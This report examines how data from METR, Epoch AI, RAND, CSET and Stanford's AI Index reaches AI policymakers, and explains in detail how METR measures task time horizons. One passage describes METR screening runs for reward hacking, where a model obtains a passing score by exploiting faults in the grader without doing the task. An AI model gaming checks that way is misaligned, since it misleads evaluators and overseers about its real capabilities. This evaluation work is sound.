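# METR, Epoch AI, RAND and Other Nonprofit Data as Policy Evidence on AI

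## The organisations, their data and how it reaches officials

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence, or plan power supply and export controls around it, need to know how long a task an AI system can finish on its own, how much computing went into training it, how soon its developers will run short of electricity or training text, and whether it could help somebody plan a biological attack. No national statistical office publishes this information, and officials have instead taken much of it from nonprofit and university groups. The most important here are METR, Epoch AI, RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Index at Stanford University.

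The gap in official statistics has fairly ordinary causes. Statistical offices send questionnaires to firms and households, and a firm can easily report that it uses AI but not what the system is capable of. Measuring capability requires running the system on a set of tasks, and usually paying skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison. A handful of companies hold the figures for training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, and they often keep them private. Both quantities also change faster than an office can agree on a definition, run a survey and publish the results. Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the AI Index, describes AI as a field "evolving faster than most efforts to measure it".

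The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Ten months later, the European Commission was still collecting methods for applying these categories. Its *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) says that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025. This work produced six external studies on how to identify, classify and assess the computing, capabilities and risks of such models.

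### Five bodies of very different size

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It says it studies the most advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, according to the EA Forum's entry *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*, and became a separate organisation in 2023. It had 30 people, according to a New York Times profile that The Indian Express reprinted in April 2026. Its main product is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to complete it.

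Epoch AI started in 2021 with volunteers who collected facts about hundreds of machine-learning models (Epoch AI, *Making sense of AI*). They founded the organisation in April 2022, after their paper on training compute had done well. It had 13 staff, several of them part-time, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*. By the time of its report on 2025, it had 21 full-time staff and had become an independent nonprofit (Epoch AI, 2026). It keeps public databases of AI models, chips, computing clusters and data centres (the last from satellite images and building permits). It also writes reports that project trends, but most of its output is shorter. In 2025 it published 14 reports and papers and 38 "Data Insights", brief notes around a single graph that Epoch intends as citable sources for busy readers.

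RAND is much larger than METR or Epoch AI. It dates from 1948 and had about 2,087 employees in June 2026, according to an estimate by the workforce data vendor Revelio Labs (*How many employees does The RAND have?*). It studies AI alongside many other subjects, including health care, education and defence. RAND is a nonprofit whose sponsors include US government agencies, and it operates four federally funded research and development centres, which are independent bodies that do research for the US government and advise its leaders. It mainly produces commissioned research reports. The most important one for this subject is *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study of whether AI helps people plan such an attack.

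CSET opened in January 2019 as a policy research organisation within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. On its third anniversary, it counted 53 full-time staff, 65 datasets ready for analysis, 357 translations of key documents from Russia and China, and nearly 240 million scholarly documents. Its reports based on these holdings cover talent, data, chips and national security. In the CSET annual report for 2025, its director calls it the largest research organisation in the world working on AI policy.

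The AI Index is more a publication than an organisation. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has published it annually for close to a decade, under a steering committee. The latest edition, *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (Sajadieh, Fattorini and colleagues, 2026), appeared in April with 23 named authors and an accompanying set of raw data. Policymakers come first in its list of intended readers.

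### Different kinds of evidence

These organisations produce different kinds of figures, and how a figure can be wrong depends on its source.

METR hired software experts, timed them on a set of tasks, and tests new AI models on the same tasks. Each model adds a point to METR's time horizon chart. This makes the time horizon a data series, meaning a measurement that the same body repeats or extends over time under a stated method. Readers can compare one point with the next, and the usual worry is whether the tasks resemble the work people care about. METR's tasks are limited to programming and AI research.

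Epoch's database of models is also a data series, but most of the figures policymakers want from it are estimates. The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a large training run takes something like 10^25 of them. Where a company does not publish its total, Epoch's staff estimate it from what else is known about the model, so some rows of the table are more reliable than others. CSET's datasets have a related weakness, because their totals depend on how people decide what counts as an AI paper or an AI job. CSET had spent more than 40,000 hours curating and annotating its data by its third anniversary.

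A projection is a step further from observation. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) extends the growth trend in the size of training datasets and compares it with an estimate of all the text and images available. Its finding is the date when the datasets would become as large as that supply. The date depends on the trend holding and the estimate being right, and an error in either moves it by years.

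RAND's biological study is a red-team study, an exercise in which people play an adversary to find out what an attacker could achieve. Mouton and colleagues report a single exercise, using the AI models of its time. Because it is not part of a data series, it cannot show a trend or give officials a current value. A later experiment with newer models would be a new study, and its results would be comparable only if it used the same method.

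The AI Index's staff gather figures from many sources, add some of their own, and publish the result in an annual report. This is convenient for a civil servant who needs one reference for a dozen facts, but a figure in the Index may come from another organisation. Epoch AI lists the AI Index among the clients that commissioned data from it in 2025, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told Epoch that his colleagues at the Index use Epoch's material extensively. An official who finds the same number in the Index and in Epoch's work may think that two sources agree when there is only one.

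### Who checks the work

Little of this research that officials read on a given day has been through peer review, in which a journal or conference picks outside experts to assess a study before it comes out. A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before that step, or without it. In machine learning, conferences do much of the refereeing that journals do in other sciences, and two of the best-known papers here passed conference review.

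METR announced its result on 19 March 2025 in a web post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), and released a preprint under the same title (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, later accepted the paper for the main track of its December 2025 meeting. The proceedings version is titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and the added word "Software" limits the claim to the kind of task METR had tested. The refereed abstract gives a time horizon of around 110 minutes for the best models of the day, such as OpenAI's o3, and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

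The referees reviewed those figures, but not the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, because those models came out after the conference had accepted the paper. The profile in The Indian Express credits them with a much faster doubling time of three to four months in the latest stretch of the chart. Citing the conference paper for these recent points wrongly implies that they were peer reviewed. Review could hardly have kept up in any case, because nearly nine months passed between the web post and the conference, and a time horizon that doubles every seven months more than doubles in that period.

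Epoch's projection of the supply of text took longer to reach a conference, about a year and a half from its first version. That version went online in November 2022 and projected that high-quality language data would run out before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a revision released in June 2024, put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. The revision appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The title labels it a position paper, which argues for a view and does not have to report a new experiment. The two dates are not strictly comparable, because the 2022 version split text into high and low quality and the 2024 version adjusted a single stock for quality and repetition.

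Think tanks have a third arrangement, internal review, in which the publisher organises the checking of its own work. RAND has had written standards for this since 1997. The current set, *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, dates from 2022 and comes with guidance for reviewing a project at its start, while it is under way and when the product is ready. Reviewers check, among other things, whether the findings follow from the methods and whether the authors have documented their data, assumptions and limitations. RAND calls this peer review, and states in the notice attached to *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) that all its research reports "undergo rigorous peer review".

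That may well be true, and a careful internal reviewer can be harder to satisfy than a tired conference referee. But a journal loses nothing by rejecting a paper, while a think tank often has a sponsor waiting for the report. Some institutions make their review more independent. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, send a finished draft to experts who did not write it, then have one or two external experts act as arbiters of the revised document.

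The label on a RAND document also matters more than the name on the cover, because "RAND found" could introduce a research report, a working paper or an external publication. The biological study of 2024 is a research report, so the rule about review applies to it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper, and RAND warns that such papers may not have been formally edited or peer reviewed. The third label, "external publication", covers work that appeared elsewhere, such as *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a four-page piece in *Nature*. It applies to book chapters as well as journal articles, so the label alone does not show whether the work was peer reviewed.

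### Versions and snapshots

Review doesn't stop figures from going out of date. A figure copied from a changing data series is a snapshot, which records the state of the series on that day. It can be accurate when an official copies it and wrong when the document comes out. The remedy is versioned data, whose successive releases carry a date or a number so that a reader can tell which one a document used. The yearly editions of the AI Index are versioned, and so are the two dated papers on the supply of text. If a database changes in place and the official writes only "Epoch AI" beside the number, nobody can later reconstruct what the official saw.

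In an early example, a Stanford study made headlines in April 2024 with the prediction that the largest AI models could run out of new text by the end of that year. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, traced the figure to a projection by Epoch and reported that the study's leader did not expect AI companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade. Epoch published its revised dates seven weeks later. A minister who cited the Stanford study in a speech before then would have repeated a precise forecast that its own source no longer believed.

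### Routes into government

Citation is the most visible way the data reaches officials. Epoch AI's list of documents that mention its work includes a Federal Reserve staff note of October 2025 on AI competition among advanced economies and the International Energy Agency's April 2025 report *Energy and AI*. An analyst can find a chart and include it without anyone in government having spoken to Epoch.

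Officials choose the question when they commission work. The Commission did so for its six studies, which informed its guidelines on which companies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover. METR has a contract to give the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, technical assistance on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. In 2025 Epoch did paid consulting for the same office and for the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that also tests AI models itself. Commissioned research is RAND's normal way of working.

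Governments also ask for views. The Commission prepared those same guidelines through a public consultation, where organisations can submit data without a contract. Legislatures hold hearings, and RAND and CSET both regularly produce expert testimony. Epoch's staff briefed members of the US Congress at a conference in 2025, and have also briefed congressional aides and the UK government's AI directorate. METR belongs to an AI safety consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. Figures that reach officials in these ways are hard to trace afterwards, because briefings are seldom cited.

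Knowledge of the data also reaches government when researchers take jobs there. One of CSET's three original goals was to prepare its staff for careers in policymaking, and after three years it reported that many former employees had moved into important policy positions at all levels of government. Someone who spends two years cleaning a dataset on Chinese chip imports and then joins an export-control office will know where the data is and presumably what is wrong with it, which is more than a citation usually conveys.

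Staff also move between the organisations or divide their time between them. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists Lennart Heim, who co-wrote both papers on the supply of text, as a strategy specialist whose main job was leading research on computing at RAND. Ajeya Cotra was on Epoch's board in January 2026 and appears on METR's list of technical staff. METR has also paid Epoch to develop a test of long software projects. An official who consults all three organisations for independent opinions may therefore hear from some of the same people.

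## How METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizons are measured in the time that skilled people took to do the same tasks as the AI models. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new values. METR does not publish the agents' running times.

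### The tasks and the people who time them

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66, called SWAA (software atomic actions), take a person between one and 30 seconds. One is to pick out the shell script from four files, one of which is named "run.sh". METR wrote these tasks so that it could place early models such as GPT-2 on the chart. Another 97 tasks, from a collection called HCAST, take from a minute to 30 hours. They include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours.

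A program scores every attempt. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, METR converts the score to a pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

Most of the human testers, whom METR calls baseliners, were contractors in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the models while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other testers. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, because its usual set-up adds seconds of delay, which would distort the timing of a two-second task. The paper draws on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

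A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR chose the geometric mean because a few people take much longer than the rest, and because it predicts the models' results better. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no successful timed attempt, so its researchers estimated the length.

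### Running the models

METR connects each model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Staff adjust the set-up on a small, separate group of tasks before starting the full run. For the paper, METR ran about eight attempts per task, and its tracker now describes six.

Before calculating anything, staff check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide the scores. The best models fail few of the shorter tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on a small number of long ones. If reviewers decide that three or four passes on those long tasks were cheating, a model's horizon could change by hours.

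The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR doesn't measure every model. After its 8 May 2026 update, the tracker had no value for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

### One curve, two horizons

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

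$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *p* is the predicted chance that the model succeeds. METR estimates the other two numbers, *h* and *β*, separately for each model by choosing the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.

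METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. It groups them into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task that is alone in its family.

The length at which the model succeeds with any other probability follows from the same two numbers:

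$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a good example. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. The post gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, but this includes a correction that raised it by 9% from about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon and the uncorrected 80% horizon imply a slope of about 0.595. For 80% success, the bracket in the formula is 1/0.8 − 1, which is one quarter. Raising a quarter to the power of 1/0.595 gives about 0.097, and 719 minutes times 0.097 is about 70 minutes.

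The same curve predicts that Opus 4.6 succeeds at about 74% of two-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. If the curve's slope were 1, the model's 50% horizon would still be 12 hours, but its 80% horizon would be three hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has grown from between four and six for the models Kwa and colleagues studied to about ten for Opus 4.6.

The fitted curve has a single slope, so a model's results on very easy tasks affect its horizon on hard ones. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. When a strong model occasionally fails a trivial task, the fit flattens the curve to account for the failure, and a flatter curve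 crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

A model's chance of success on a particular task as long as its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The interval and the trend line

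METR calculates a confidence interval for each horizon by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling its own results. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each new sample. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The first published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a METR note on the method's limits that they had no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

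The trend is more reliable than the individual points. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for machines, every model's horizon would come out too high together, and the slope of the line through them would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the fit gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which is the source of the "seven months" that most people quote.

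In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was faulty. It also moved the runs from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, but this made little difference to the results.

The new suite did not change the estimated doubling time since 2019, but it considerably shortened the estimate for recent years. The annual growth factors below are calculated as 2^(365 / doubling time in days).

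| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original suite | Growth per year | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 3.6 times | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 4.6 times | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 10 times | 88.6 days | 17 times |

A one-hour horizon would grow to 13 hours in two years at the slowest of these rates and to about 300 hours at the fastest. All six rates come from METR, so "METR's doubling time" is ambiguous unless the fitting period is also given. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart a doubling time of four months. METR had reported seven months, and mentioned four only as a possible acceleration in 2024.

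The top row hardly moves partly because METR reused its earlier values for the oldest models instead of testing them again. In the rows below, the line is steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models had not changed, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The shorter periods also have less data behind them. For the new fit since 2023, the interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, equivalent to growth of between 11-fold and 5-fold a year. The original paper expressed low confidence in a trend from 2024 alone because it rested on seven leading models.

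METR revised the values again on 3 March 2026, this time to correct a mistake. The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. This inflated the 50% horizons of strong models and reduced those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, so those for recent years are probably slightly too short. The effect is small, since a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

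### Running out of long tasks

A much bigger problem is that the suite is nearly too easy for the best models. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and none longer than 30 hours. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. A month after introducing the expanded suite, METR (2026) described it as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026.

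When a model nears the limit of what METR's task suite can measure, a handful of tasks can greatly change its result. When METR excluded the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop was mainly due to four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 nearly always succeeded on them, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR guesses that the model is very good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench.

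The shape of the curve also matters more here. METR tried nearly a dozen alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of these results fall within the published intervals only because those intervals are so wide.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". It gave the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, which is a lower bound, but fitting a trend line requires a specific value. If a reader plots the model at exactly 16 hours, the line bends down only because METR lacks long enough tasks. Using the fitted curve's estimate instead makes the trend line depend on an extrapolation.

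On 20 November 2026, METR presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks allow METR to measure more capable models, but they also make human timing more expensive. For eight-hour tasks, METR was already relying mostly on estimates of how long people would take.

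### How good are the human times?

Everything on the chart depends on the human completion times, and critics have found several errors in them. Some make the times too long and others too short, so the errors partly cancel out.

METR bases its estimate of a task's length only on successful human attempts. On the longest tasks, testers often succeeded less than half the time, and those who finished were probably the faster ones. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are. They left out the failures because many had nothing to do with difficulty. Some testers lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or to give up early and move to a task that paid better. When the researchers calculated a time horizon for the testers themselves, it was about an hour and a half, although METR had paid them for up to eight hours per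 task. They consider this figure artificially low, for the same reasons they left out the failures.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

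Noise in the estimates of task length has the opposite effect, exaggerating the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be there partly because somebody overestimated their length. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the post warns against relying on that number and says the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

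The measured length of a task depends on who is timed. METR took five problems from its own software projects and had both the regular maintainers and outside contractors solve them. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One problem took the maintainer five minutes and the contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the code. This definition is sensible, but an experienced employee would need much less time for the same task.

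METR generally replies that these errors affect the level of the chart much more than its slope. The note for METR points out that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with task length would hardly change the doubling time. This argument works well for the full series, which rises from two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or about 13 doublings. If METR had overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, correcting the error would remove one of those doublings. The argument is weaker for the fits that start in 2024. GPT-4o, released that year, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite, only six doublings below Opus 4.5, and losing one of six would be a serious error. The note mentions a similar worry from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that a systematic mistake in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort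 the apparent acceleration in 2025.

The paper gives an example of such a distortion. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with time estimates by annotators, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They attribute the difference partly to the annotators, who had underestimated how long the easiest problems would take METR's contractors. This lowered the horizons of the weaker models and made progress look faster. ErnestScribbler raises another possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers. The published data don't show whether this happened, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the records.

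A related criticism is that human time may not be an even measure of difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical preprint, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. GPT-4's horizon was at the bottom of this range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, at 60 minutes in early 2025, was above it. Some of the growth between them may therefore have required little improvement, and the doublings since then probably represent more improvement than the same number before.

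### How far the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Few penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with other people or other AI agents. Real work is often less tidy. Benchmarks also have a selection effect, because designers mostly write tasks that current models fail but might manage in a year or two, as METR acknowledges in its note. AI companies can also train their models on anything a program can grade.

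Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is decent evidence for the measured rate of improvement, but not for the length of tasks that models can complete at a given time. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

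Time horizons can be very different outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though with less detailed data. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR found that horizons grew exponentially in other domains too.

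The best comparison with actual work comes from an AI company, OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two hours in October, while METR's chart had shown 12 hours for a model released in February.

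In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He is right that nobody should read the chart as a measure of research work. His claim about the growing gap is weaker, because he compares OpenAI's results with forecasts and with horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores, neither of which METR measured. OpenAI's hours and METR's may also not be comparable. METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the code, 12 contractor hours would be equivalent to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. METR's ratio is weak evidence because it is based on five problems, but it is large enough to explain the whole difference.

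METR has begun to test work that no program can grade. For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to a researcher's daily work, but METR needs experts to score them, and experts can disagree about whether a research idea is good but not about whether a script runs.

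## How officials use and misread METR's task-length figure

METR told the US government about its time horizon result four days before it told the public. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), dated 15 March, advised officials preparing the US AI Action Plan and cited "forthcoming research" on the length of task that AI can handle. METR wrote that this length had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and that if the trend continued, AI would handle month-long tasks within another five years. METR listed this first among three factors it wanted the plan to take into account. It also recommended that the government lead work on standards for measuring capabilities such as "long-horizon autonomy".

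The numbers agree with the paper. Doubling every seven months gives about 380-fold growth in five years, so "more than 100-fold" was a conservative estimate. Going from 30 minutes to a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, takes a little over eight doublings, or just under five years.

The submission's wording was less precise than its numbers. Kwa and colleagues define the horizon by a 50% success rate, but the submission mentioned only "a given level of reliability". It also left out that the tasks were mostly software, and forecast that AI would do month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts". If the paper's trend continued, AI would have a 50% chance of completing a month-long software task by 2030. An official who read only the submission could reasonably expect AI to do a month of expert work dependably in any field by then.

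### British time horizons for cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own version of METR's measurement and described it in a May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI took a set of self-contained cybersecurity tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a weakness in a website, and assigned each one the time an expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The post focuses on the 80% horizon, and AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time.

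In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, so the best model a year later would reach 45 minutes at the November rate and 94 minutes at the February rate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI considers it unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

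Like METR, AISI has too few long tasks. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Within the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the capped results understate what the models can do.

The post is a good example of how to report such a figure. AISI explains that Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon applies at 80% success on tasks similar to those in its suite, with AISI's own set-up and token limit. It shows the uncertainty around each model's horizon and reports that leaving out any one model would have changed the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also warns that the fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

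For comparison with its own result, AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* wrongly attributes this calculation to METR.) The agreement gives AISI's result some support because the tasks are different. But both organisations measure difficulty by how long tasks take humans, so they would share any error this method causes.

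Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, also applied METR's method to cyberattacks, with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. In this study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, a quarter of the 12 hours METR measured on its own tasks. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, which may account for some of the gap.

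### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used METR's trend to describe what AI can do now and what it might do by 2030. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the report, so its wording probably reached many ministries.

In their chapter on capabilities, Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems succeed 50% of the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes. They are less careful in the list of key developments at the front, where they write that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour. "Reliably" here means 80% of the time. Later in the report, they warn that 80% is probably too low for autonomous use in many professional settings, but a minister who reads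 only the key developments will miss this.

They project that, if the seven-month doubling continues, AI could complete software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and days by the end of the decade, with an 80% success rate. The arithmetic is sound. From 25 minutes in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the trend reaches almost seven hours at the end of 2027 and about ten working days at the start of 2030. They add that success rates fall as tasks get longer, and that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They also describe four OECD scenarios, ranging from stalled progress to acceleration, and call all four plausible.

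The report's figures for current models were already too low when it appeared in February 2026, because it covered evidence published before December 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that February, and METR puts its 80% time horizon at 1 hour 16 minutes, about three times the 25 minutes in the report.

Summaries of the report left out some of its qualifications. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing, states that AI can now autonomously complete software tasks "requiring multiple hours of human programmer time", without giving a success rate in that sentence. The claim is true only if succeeding half the time counts as being able to complete a task. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* was more careful, limiting the claim to "certain software engineering tasks" and mentioning that AI cannot carry out lengthy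 projects on its own.

### A speech, a UN report and a minister's answer

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that the length of software task AI could complete doubled roughly every seven months "in 2019" and around every four months "in 2024" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). Her footnotes cite METR's original post and Time Horizon 1.1, but METR's doubling times cover models released from a given year onwards, not single years. METR fitted the seven-month figure to models released from 2019 onwards. In Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is 4.3 months for models since 2023 and just under three months for models since 2024, so Breeden's "around four months" matches the figure for models since 2023.

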